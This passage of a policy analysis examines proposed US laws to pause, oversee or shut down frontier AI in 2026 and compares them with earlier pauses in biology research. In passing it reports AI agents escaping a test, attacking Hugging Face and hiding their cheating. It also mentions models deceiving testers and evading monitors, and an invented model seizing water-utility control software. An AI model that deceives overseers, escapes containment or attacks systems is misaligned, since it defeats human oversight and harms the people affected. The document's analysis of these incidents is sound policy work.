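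## The Sanders–Casar bill: a pause until a regulator exists

Trahan and Gottheimer criticised Trump's task force but did not call for a halt to AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar had already proposed one on 23 September 2026, six days before the White House Accord, when they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would immediately stop work on advanced AI in the United States until a new federal department had written rules for it. This is the "restriction first" position, although part of the bill goes further.

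### A permanent ban and a temporary pause

The bill contains two main restrictions, which news reports often treated as one. The first is a permanent ban on superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than people. The second is a pause on developing advanced AI systems. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that these are systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. An operation is a single calculation, and 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

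| | Superintelligence | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the bill covers | AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity | Systems trained with 10^25 or more operations |
| When the limit starts | At once | At once |
| When it ends | Never | When the new department is running and has set its rules |
| What comes afterwards | The department supervises the destruction of any such system | Companies need a charter to build advanced AI, and approval before they deploy it |

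Only the pause is "restriction first". The ban would remain under any framework, and even a department with excellent tests and plenty of staff would have to enforce it. A legislator could therefore vote for such a pause and reject the ban, or the reverse. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

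Casar says the pause would apply only to the most advanced systems, but the threshold is lower than this suggests. Outside researchers generally estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so the pause would stop a company from training a new model with as much computation as the best one from three years earlier. People could probably keep using most existing chatbots.

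Accounts differ on how the bill treats a third group of systems, and the differences would matter a great deal to developers. Roll Call reports that the bill also bans AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for officials to watch for. According to the sponsors' announcement, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

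### The department and the penalties

The new Department of Artificial Intelligence would be a cabinet-level body advised by a board of scientists. Companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The department would monitor systems throughout their life cycle. It could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

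This goes well beyond the August testing framework, which lets developers decline to take part and gives officials no power to delay a release. The bill would also cover models that companies use only for their own research, like the one mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. But the regulator would be civilian, whereas the August framework relies on the National Security Agency. The sponsors have said little about the security agencies' role, except that the department would work with the State Department on international agreements.

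A company that broke the bill's rules could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. The company could also lose intellectual property and other assets connected with the violation, according to Tom's Guide. Company decision-makers, and individuals acting on their own, could go to prison for up to 20 years for a reckless violation. The sponsors compare this maximum to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

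Their announcement mentions no exemption for defence. It says "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence, but American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute excludes the federal government. The bill's definition of "entity" may therefore determine whether the Pentagon could build a system forbidden to everyone else. An exemption would fit badly with the sponsors' reasons for the ban, since a military system that escaped human control would be at least as dangerous as a commercial one.

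### The case for stopping first

Sanders mainly argues that some harms cannot be undone. He compares AI development to racing towards a cliff, and fears a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. He told reporters that if industry leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced.

The reasoning is that an unnecessary pause would lose companies money and make the public wait longer for useful products, while failing to impose a necessary one might be impossible to correct. The pause is worth having if *p* × *r* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability of an irreversible catastrophe while officials are preparing, *r* is the share of that risk that a pause would remove, *H* is the harm from the catastrophe and *C* is the loss caused by the pause.

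Suppose the catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as the pause, and its probability is 1%. If the pause removes half the risk, its expected benefit is five times its harm. If it removes only a twentieth, its expected benefit is half its harm, and Congress should not impose the pause. The share of the risk that the pause removes therefore matters just as much as the probability of catastrophe, though people who argue about the bill usually argue about the probability. That share could be low, because an American pause would not restrict foreign developers or remove the models that companies already have.

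The recent evidence bears on *p* only indirectly. Sanders' office cited the attack on Hugging Face, three intrusions by Anthropic's models during outside evaluations, and a Meta model's hack of another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access. These incidents are good evidence that developers lose control of their models. None did irreversible damage on anything like the scale Sanders fears, so the claim that such incidents will lead to a catastrophe is a forecast. Some people in the industry share it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity", according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

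Delay can also do irreversible harm. Casar hopes that AI will lead to medical breakthroughs, and a patient who dies before a treatment arrives cannot benefit from it. This makes *C* larger, though *C* would have to be enormous to outweigh a real chance of human extinction. A more awkward problem is that the argument gives no condition for ending the pause. The risk will not fall to zero when the department opens, so anyone who fully accepts the argument has a reason to extend the pause, which makes it a more natural argument for the permanent ban than for the temporary pause.

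Restricting development first also changes companies' incentives. While they are free to build, they lose nothing if the rules are late, and they may gain. OpenAI's blueprint would make government evaluations compulsory only once CAISI was ready, so a company that disliked the evaluations could lobby Congress to underfund CAISI. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the same company could not train its next model until the regulator was working, so it would probably lobby for the regulator's budget, lend it experts and answer its questions promptly.

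But the company would want the rules written quickly and would have no reason to want them strict. Officials under pressure to restart a large industry might accept a minimal set of tests drafted by its engineers. Other groups would want delay. Anyone who wanted to stop advanced AI for good could do so by holding up the department, and a firm that trained models just below the threshold would be glad to see its larger rivals wait. These incentives are therefore a better reason to expect companies to cooperate with the regulator than to expect the resulting rules to be good.

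A related argument is that the government should not learn to oversee AI by practising on systems it cannot control. The July attack lends this some support, because OpenAI's own staff missed the significance of what they saw in May, and new officials would know the models less well than they did. A pause would let the department learn on models that stayed the same while it studied them. Amodei's view that current models are worth studying, unlike those of 2023, also supports this argument.

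The effect of the pause depends largely on what counts as development. Making a model safer often means training it further, so a pause on any training of systems above the threshold might force companies to stop that work too. An exemption for safety work, like the one in Anthropic's 14-day wait, would protect useful research but also give companies a loophole.

The sponsors also argue against relying on the companies to restrain themselves. Casar said that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". Sanders' office pointed out that several AI companies had once said they would halt if their technology became difficult to operate safely, and claimed that none had taken "meaningful steps" to do so. That claim was too strong even in early September, because OpenAI had paused some of its training in August. But OpenAI chose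 what to pause and for how long, and the sponsors object to leaving those decisions to companies.

### Enforcing the pause before the department exists

The pause would start immediately, before the department meant to police AI had a secretary, staff or offices. The sponsors' announcement does not name an interim enforcer. The obvious candidate is the Justice Department, which prosecutes federal crimes and could charge an executive who broke the law without the new department's permission.

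The threat of prison might be enough to deter the largest developers. There are only a few, their senior staff are well known, and in June Anthropic shut off two models within hours because of a letter. The number of operations in a training run is also fairly easy to define, and a company knows roughly how many it will need before it starts. A prosecutor would only have to prove that a model's training passed the threshold, not that the model was dangerous.

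Detecting a violation would be harder. A modern AI chip can perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training, so a data centre with 100,000 such chips could reach 10^25 operations in about three days. The building and its electricity use would look much the same if the chips were answering customers' questions instead. An investigator could check the company's records or wait for an employee to report the training run, but a monthly inspection could easily miss it.

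Congress could reduce the gap by giving an existing agency temporary powers. CAISI already has a small staff that can test frontier models, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau tracks some chip sales, but neither has the legal power to inspect a company's training runs. A short provision requiring every developer above the threshold to declare its chips and keep its training logs would help a lot, because a false declaration is much easier to prosecute than a secret experiment.

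The longer the pause lasted, the more capable a model could also be without falling under it. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year, after two years a model just below the threshold would be as capable as one that would have needed almost four times the threshold at the start. The department could lower the threshold if it existed by then and had the authority. The bill's provisions on precursor characteristics may be meant to cover such models, but they require tests, and the government would need the department for those too.

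### If the rules never come

Roll Call reports that the pause under this bill lasts until the department has been set up and has issued safety rules, so Congress does not have to write the rules itself. A March bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law that "expressly terminates the moratorium", according to Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. A deadlocked Congress could prolong that moratorium forever by doing nothing. The September bill is less exposed to this risk and, in that respect, is better drafted.

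Congress could still delay the end of the pause, because it would have to fund the department and the Senate would have to confirm its secretary. New regulators can take a long time to start work. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in July 2010, opened a year later and had no Senate-confirmed director until July 2013. A three-year delay would be very long in AI, where companies release several generations of models a year.

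Casar prefers nuclear weapons as a precedent. According to MeriTalk, he argued at a conference in mid-September that if the heads of AI companies sign statements comparing the dangers of their technology to those of nuclear weapons, the government should oversee AI through a dedicated agency, as it did with the bomb. The United States set up its Atomic Energy Commission quickly, in 1946 and 1947, but the commission took over laboratories and staff from the army's wartime bomb project, so the government already employed the experts. Most people who understand frontier AI, by contrast, work for the companies the new department would regulate, and they are paid far more than civil servants.

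The length of the pause also depends on how the condition is worded. Stan reports that the department must be "fully staffed", whereas the sponsors' announcement uses the phrase "up and running". A large agency nearly always has some vacancies, so "fully staffed", read strictly, might never be met. A small team with a short rulebook could count as "up and running". Under that looser wording, a president who disliked the pause could end it within months by appointing friendly officials and approving weak rules, while under the stricter one, a president who liked it could prolong it by leaving posts empty.

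The sponsors' announcement includes no deadline for the department and no expiry date for the pause. Companies could ask a court to order the department to act if it delayed unreasonably, but judges are usually patient with agencies that have no statutory deadline. A slow regulator would leave the public less protected under OpenAI's blueprint, and would keep companies from resuming work under the Sanders–Casar bill. A compromise would be to set a date, perhaps a year away, after which companies could resume work under strict interim conditions, such as an outside evaluator and a ban on releasing weights. The pause would then end even if the government did nothing, and the conditions would still give the public some protection.

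The Sanders–Casar bill is unlikely to become law soon. Republicans control Congress, and the bill was still in committee in the autumn. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, doubted in September that even a bipartisan bill on AI safeguards would be ready before 2027. Trump would also have to sign the Sanders–Casar bill, unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override his veto.

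### Recognising superintelligence before someone builds it

The ban needs a definition that a developer can apply in advance, and the sponsors have used several. On 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By 23 September, their announcement required a system to exceed human performance across "most" domains. The earlier wording might have covered some AI models on sale in 2026, which already write code and solve mathematical problems better than most people.

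In *Dem Rep. Casar*, an interview clip published by Grabien, Casar described superintelligence as AI so powerful that people can no longer control it or turn it off. The bill's first definition is based on ability instead, so it would outlaw a brilliant system that always obeyed, which Casar's description would not cover. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped OpenAI's control for a while but were nowhere near outperforming humans at most things.

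Even the later wording does not specify whether a system has to outperform an average adult or the best specialist. A model that outperformed the average person in 80 subjects out of 100, but the leading experts in only ten, would count as superintelligent, and so be illegal, under the first standard but not the second. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, and a 20-year sentence would give any defendant a strong reason to challenge the law on those grounds.

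The alternative definition, a system able to destroy or disempower humanity, fits the sponsors' fears better. Ganglani (2026), a software blogger, points out in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that it could cover a narrow system with no general intelligence, such as one that designs pathogens. He also argues that enforcement would depend on forecasting. Nobody can safely test whether a system could destroy or disempower humanity, so an official would have to infer the ability from smaller tests, such as whether the model can copy itself to another computer or get past a company's defences. Experts could disagree completely about what the results show.

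Developers usually find out what a model can do after they have trained it. They can often predict its average performance from smaller models, but particular skills are harder to predict. The bill seems to allow for this, because the department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone had built. Destroying a model is easy if it is unused on a company's servers, but if it can disempower humanity, officials may have found it too late to destroy it.

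The sponsors' best answer is to act on precursors. The government can test existing models for signs that they deceive their operators or modify their own functions, and intervene before anyone builds something worse. But these traits are already common enough to complicate that approach. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents in July tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their instructions. If that counts as an ability to deceive humans, a strict ban on precursors could already apply to OpenAI's models, and the argument over superintelligence would hardly matter. If officials only had to watch for deception, the July attack would have been a warning that they had no duty to act on. Deception also makes the tests less reliable, since a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do.

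The pause does not have this problem, because it relies on a count of operations. While it lasted, it would probably block superintelligence too, since a company would be unlikely to build such a system with less computing power than GPT-4 needed. The definition would start to matter when the pause ended and companies applied for their charters. The department would then need tests that do not exist yet, and writing them would be a large part of the work the pause was meant to allow time for.

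## Research pauses in biology that came before the rules

The Sanders–Casar bill sets no deadline for the rules that would end its pause. Earlier pauses in American biology give some idea of how long such rules might take. Three times since 1974, researchers or officials have stopped risky experiments before writing the rules for them. The final rules took between 14 and 38 months, and the most recent pause continued after the government had published them.

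### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. By 1973 they could put it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied, and some researchers feared that a laboratory might create a bacterium that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have, or that would put DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, into a form that bacteria could copy. Other work could continue, though the letter urged caution about putting animal DNA into bacteria.

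The letter had no legal force, so the pause was voluntary, like Anthropic's delay of its next model. But the signers included the inventors of the main technique and had the backing of the National Academy of Sciences. No laboratory is known to have broken the pause.

The signers also asked for an international meeting and for a committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to write guidelines. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that a few experiments should stay off limits but that most could resume if the precautions matched the risk, for example by using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. This let most of the paused work restart after seven months, under an interim statement that the researchers had written themselves. NIH issued its guidelines in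 June 1976, 23 months after the letter.

The guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money, and NIH (2026) still describes them as a condition of its awards. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 to extend them to private companies, but passed none. Most companies followed the guidelines anyway. The best-known early breach was by university researchers in San Francisco, who were racing other teams to copy the insulin gene. In 1977 they used a piece of carrier DNA before NIH had certified it, and later destroyed the results. Some researchers therefore broke a binding rule when there was a valuable product to win, even though researchers had kept to a voluntary pause when little money was at stake.

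Some critics think the scientists overreacted. James Watson, who signed the letter, later regretted it, and NIH began relaxing its guidelines within a few years as experience suggested that most of the experiments were safe. Others object that the scientists at Asilomar left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda, and that the public had almost no say. Two weeks after NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for seven months while it held its own review.

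### The funding pause of 2014

Gain-of-function research covers any genetic change that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). The dispute is about the small part that could make a pathogen deadlier or more contagious. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers declared a voluntary 60-day pause in January 2012 but kept it for a year.

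In 2014 staff at US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and forgotten vials of smallpox turned up in a storeroom. Wolinetz (2024), a former NIH official, told the Senate that the White House responded by ordering a review of biosafety and biosecurity policy. On 17 October it also stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It could only ask researchers with existing grants or private money to stop. The pause halted 21 projects at first, but NIH later exempted ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS.

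Officials then commissioned a roughly 1,000-page study of the risks and benefits, and an expert board finished its recommendations in May 2016. The White House published guidance in January 2017, but the health department did not adopt a review framework until December, ending the pause after 38 months. Under the framework, a panel had to review any experiment likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen before the department would fund it. Privately funded work was still exempt.

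How strictly NIH applied the pause is disputed. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, published by U.S. Right to Know, which campaigns on this issue, alleges that in 2016 an NIH committee let a coronavirus project at the Wuhan Institute of Virology go ahead on untested assumptions. NIH itself said in 2021 that EcoHealth Alliance, the American group that held the grant, had failed to report promptly that an altered virus had grown more than the grant's terms allowed. EcoHealth disputed this. Whichever account is right, the officials funding the research also decided whether the pause covered it.

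Virologists complained that the pause delayed work on vaccines and on predicting which viruses might spread, while supporters of restrictions found the new framework too narrow and too secretive. The panel reviewed only a few projects in its first years. It approved bird flu work by Fouchier and Kawaoka in 2018, and the public learned of this from *Science* the following year.

### The suspension of May 2025

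On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered a third pause. His order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), lists seven outcomes of concern, including making a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment. Agencies had to suspend federal funding for any experiment that sought or achieved one of these outcomes and could have serious consequences for society. They also had to end such funding in China, in other "countries of concern" and wherever oversight was inadequate. The White House science office had 120 days to write a new policy.

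The 2025 pause came just as a policy written under the Biden administration was due to take effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the policy was to start on 6 May, one day after Trump's order, and that research institutions had prepared for it. Trump told officials to revise or replace it. On 7 May, before a replacement was in place, NIH withdrew the notice that put the Biden policy into effect and stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research, according to NIH's *Implementation Update*.

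Trump's order allowed agencies to make exceptions as long as they reported them to the White House, but in June NIH announced that it would accept no requests for exceptions. It also gave institutions 12 days to search their research for projects that NIH had missed (NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025)). Since NIH was paying for the work, it could enforce the pause by withholding the money. There is little public evidence of anyone defying the pause, and more evidence that it covered too much research. Treatment Action Group, a health advocacy organisation, reported that NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them related to tuberculosis, and that its deputy director had flagged another 172 for possible suspension. Scientists who study why tuberculosis drugs stop working may need to grow resistant bacteria, which is one of the seven outcomes, even though the disease has long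 been widespread and basic research on it is far from what most people mean by engineering a pandemic.

The American Society for Microbiology told NIH on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions were hampering the development of treatments and diagnostics (ASM 2025). The organisations represented many of the researchers who stood to lose funding, but they were objecting to the suspension of particular grants, and nobody had shown that each of those projects was dangerous.

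The 120-day deadline passed on 2 September 2025 with no policy. Gerald Parker, who led the White House's work on pandemic preparedness, had resigned in July, and STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns* (2025) described his departure as a sign of broader disarray. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts of the policy for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason to miss the deadline.

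The science office approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on 20 July 2026, according to ASPR, 441 days after the order and 321 days late. The policy turns part of the pause into a permanent ban on federal funding. Projects that might only "potentially" produce one of the outcomes can go ahead if an independent body finds that they fall outside the ban. The body has 90 days for a normal review, or 30 if the project is urgent for a public health emergency or national security. The ban does not prohibit developing essential medical products or defences against bioterrorism.

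The suspension stays in place after the policy's publication until agencies have issued detailed guidance and set up the review body. The review body was due by 18 October, and the guidance was due by 17 November under one part of the policy and by mid-January 2027 under another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirmed that flagged projects would stay paused in the meantime. As of early December, 19 months after Trump's order, there was no sign that NIH had issued its guidance or lifted the suspension.

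Critics still disagree about the result. The microbiologists' society objected that the banned categories were too broad and would weaken the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed the ban because it would cover experiments like those of Fouchier and Kawaoka. The federal government paused that kind of work in 2014, allowed it again after 38 months of deliberation, and has now prohibited funding for it.

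### Whether the pauses sped up the rules

| Start of the pause | Time until written rules | When most of the paused work could resume | Who wrote the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1974 | 7 months for the interim statement, 23 for the NIH guidelines | After 7 months | Mainly scientists in the field, then NIH |
| October 2014 | 38 months | After 38 months, apart from the exempted projects | Officials, advised by an expert board |
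| May 2025 | 14 months | Not by early December 2026 | Officials |

The government has also rewritten its biology rules without a pause. It asked its expert board to re-examine the 2017 framework in early 2022 and published the Biden policy about 26 months later, in May 2024. In September 2025, NIH began replacing its nearly 50-year-old recombinant DNA guidelines. It published a draft for comment in August 2026 (NIH's *Request for Comment*, 2026), while laboratories carried on under the old guidelines. There is no clear sign that a pause makes officials write rules faster, though there are too few cases to measure an effect and some of the rules were harder to write than others.

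Companies waiting to resume work under the Sanders–Casar bill would have a reason to press for quick rules. This incentive worked very well in 1974 because the scientists who wanted to resume wrote the interim rules themselves. Researchers were just as impatient in 2014 and 2025, but the officials who controlled the timetable lost nothing by being late. AI companies have much more influence over officials than tuberculosis researchers do, so they would probably get rules sooner.

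The 2025 pause has continued after the condition Trump first set for it was met. His order suspended the research "at least until" the new policy was complete, and the policy then added the guidance and the review body as further conditions. Some of this delay has a purpose, since a review requirement has little effect until there is a body to do the reviews. But the tuberculosis projects have had to wait for a system that officials designed mainly for more dangerous work.

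The missed deadline also had no consequences. Trump could have ordered that the Biden policy take effect on 2 September 2025 if its replacement was not ready. Officials who disliked that policy would then have had a reason to finish on time, and researchers would have had some rules to work under if officials were late. The Asilomar statement similarly gave researchers interim rules for 16 months while NIH wrote its guidelines. It is a precedent for letting AI companies resume work under interim conditions.

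### The administration's reasons

President Trump ordered a pause on dangerous gain-of-function research in biology 16 months before he rejected new limits on AI in September 2026. In the order, he argued that such research, if left unrestricted, could cause widespread deaths and damage the economy and national security. He blamed the Biden administration for allowing it with too little oversight and for funding research in China, and pointed to Covid-19 as a warning. VOA's *U.S. Ends Gain of Function Research*, a government editorial, argued that scientific progress "must never come at the expense of public safety or national security", an argument Sanders could make about AI in almost the same words.

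The administration has been much more permissive where AI and biology meet. Under the July policy, scientists can still use federal money to design new forms of biological agents on a computer, unless the project involves a country or institution of concern. The restrictions begin when someone proposes to make one. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), a group of officials will monitor the use of AI in biology for the White House, which is not barring funding for it.

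The two positions can be consistent. Officials concluded that the worst gain-of-function experiments have too little benefit to justify their risks, whereas they expect AI to bring enormous economic and military advantages. A country also loses little to its rivals by giving up experiments that make bird flu more contagious, but the administration would say it loses a great deal by giving up the lead in AI.

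But this argument is about how much harm a restriction would do, not whether a framework has to come first. In biology, Trump stopped the research one day before a framework was due to take effect, because he considered the framework inadequate. The July policy also weakens Sean Cairncross's argument that regulation goes out of date too quickly. The policy replaced a fixed list of pathogens with a definition based on what an experiment might produce, so the rules can cover organisms that nobody has made yet. But this more flexible definition is also vaguer, as the tuberculosis researchers discovered.

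### How far the comparison with AI holds

All three pauses were easier to start than a pause in frontier AI would be. In 2014 and 2025 the government stopped funding the research. Private investors and customers finance most frontier AI development, so officials have no grant to suspend. They could refuse to buy from a company that kept training larger models, but the Pentagon wants those models, and Anthropic listed its shares in November despite its dispute with the department.

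The 1974 pause did not depend on government money, which makes it look more like the pacing that AI companies have discussed. There are fewer frontier AI developers than there were laboratories able to work with recombinant DNA, but the main difference is that the scientists of 1974 mostly had no commercial rivals. A biologist who waited seven months might lose the credit for a discovery, while an AI company that waits could lose customers and investors. Even in biology this was changing. Stanford applied for a patent on the main recombinant DNA technique during the pause, and the biotechnology company Genentech opened in 1976, a few months before NIH issued its guidelines.

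The 1974 pause was also clearer about what scientists had to stop doing. A scientist knows before starting whether an experiment will put a toxin gene into a bacterium. The outcomes listed in the 2025 order are harder to predict, and NIH suspended research that many scientists thought harmless. An AI pause based on computing power would be more like the 1974 pause, and one based on dangerous capabilities would be more like the 2025 pause.

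Privately funded research has been a gap in the biology rules for 50 years. Trump's order set a deadline of 1 November 2025 for a strategy to limit privately funded gain-of-function research and a proposal for any new law the strategy needed. In July 2026 the government was still planning to have a working group explore the question, and it acknowledged in a footnote that stopping all such research would take a new statute. Bills from early 2025 listed by GAO, Congress's audit office, would also have worked through federal funding. A binding pause in AI development would need the kind of law that biology still lacks, because nearly all the work it stopped would be private.

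## Bills in Congress that create oversight and a power to stop together

Congress would have to pass a new law to stop private AI development, but the law could be much narrower than the Sanders–Casar bill. House members introduced three narrower bills between July and November 2026. Each would set up some oversight of frontier AI and also let officials hold back or shut down a dangerous model, which is the "both at once" position. The bills differ most in the evidence officials would need before acting and in who would bear the consequences if officials were late.

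### Who would check the models

An earlier bill, proposed in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut), would have the Energy Department test every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its model, even as an open-weight model, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

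The senators made release depend on cooperating with the tests, and apparently not on the results. A company could therefore cooperate and then release a model that the tests had shown to be very good at helping to build weapons. Congress would deal with that problem later. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, possibly with licences. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

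The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, relies on private inspectors. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a government-licensed independent verification organisation. The verifier could demand records and access to systems, including those for models the company used only internally, and would report to the government at least every six months. Every frontier developer, whatever its size, would have to report a serious incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened.

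A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license the verifiers and write the rules. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill establishes the office only in a single line of its definitions. The June draft on which the bill is based would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) of the July version does not mention this funding.

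The standard is also loose. A verifier would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so a company that expected its model to cure cancer could justify a great deal of risk. The under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could extend the law to dangerous models below the threshold.

Trahan wants a civilian regulator, and said her bill would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, "out in the open", and not "buried inside the national security apparatus", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, prefer the security agencies. Their American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would make developers give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a new or substantially modified model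 before release. The NSA would check the model for abilities useful in serious cyberattacks or in making chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer argued on 17 November that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. His point about clearances is a good one for tests involving weapons, since a proper test may depend on classified information. His point about capacity is weaker, because the NSA would also have to build up its capacity.

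The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would not require regular testing. It covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, if the company earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. The company would have to be able to cut off users, stop the model from running and shut it down. It would also have 15 days to report a serious incident to the Department of Homeland Security. OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents on 20 July, so this limit would have let it wait until 4 August, while the Frontier Act's 72-hour limit would have run out on 23 July.

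### What would justify a stop

Under the Frontier Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a company's development, internal use or release of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The harm would have to result from the model helping someone make a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

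The word "imminent" may do little to limit the power. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a risk can be present for years before it leads to any harm. A secretary could therefore use the power against almost any dangerous model, though a judge might require the harm itself to be close.

The secretary could act without waiting for a verifier, but a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it within 72 hours. A provisional order would need only a preliminary judgement and would last up to 45 days. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new one. If the company asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order. Anthropic had no such hearing in June, and Howard Lutnick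 published no finding.

According to the sponsors' summary, federal officials would have no other way to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This rule might not have prevented the June withdrawal, because an official could still use export controls by citing another reason, such as the fear of foreign military use that Lutnick mentioned in his letter.

Under Gottheimer and Lawler's bill, the NSA would make recommendations after its review, and a developer would generally have to carry them out before releasing the model. The bill would not require a finding of catastrophic risk.

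Under the Kill Switch Act, the homeland security secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Some of these incidents are fairly minor, such as a model hiding an action from a monitoring system or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Others include a model resisting shutdown, or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over any AI system that "can cause catastrophic harm", which is broader than the power in the bill's text.

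The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. In *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu cited recent hacks by AI agents as a reason to pass the bill this year, but OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they attacked Hugging Face. The bill defines one kind of testing, red-teaming, as taking place in a controlled environment, so a court might decide that the test ended when the agents got out. The bill may also not apply because it covers companies that offer their technology to others, and the model mainly responsible was for OpenAI's own research. Congress could settle both points with a short amendment. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the Frontier Act, was already trying in August to add containment rules to that bill because of the attack, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER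 Act* (Kelley, 2026).

### One dangerous model under the three bills

Tarn, the invented company whose model took over a water utility's control software in four of ten tests, illustrates how the bills would work. Suppose that all of them have been in force for several years and that Tarn is large enough for each to cover it. Tarn finishes the model on 1 March and starts using it to help build a successor. It runs the water test on 10 March and plans to release the model on 1 May.

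| | Frontier Act | American AI Security Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Commerce secretary | NSA | Homeland security secretary |
| When | From March, once the test shows the danger | After Tarn submits the model for review | After an incident outside testing |
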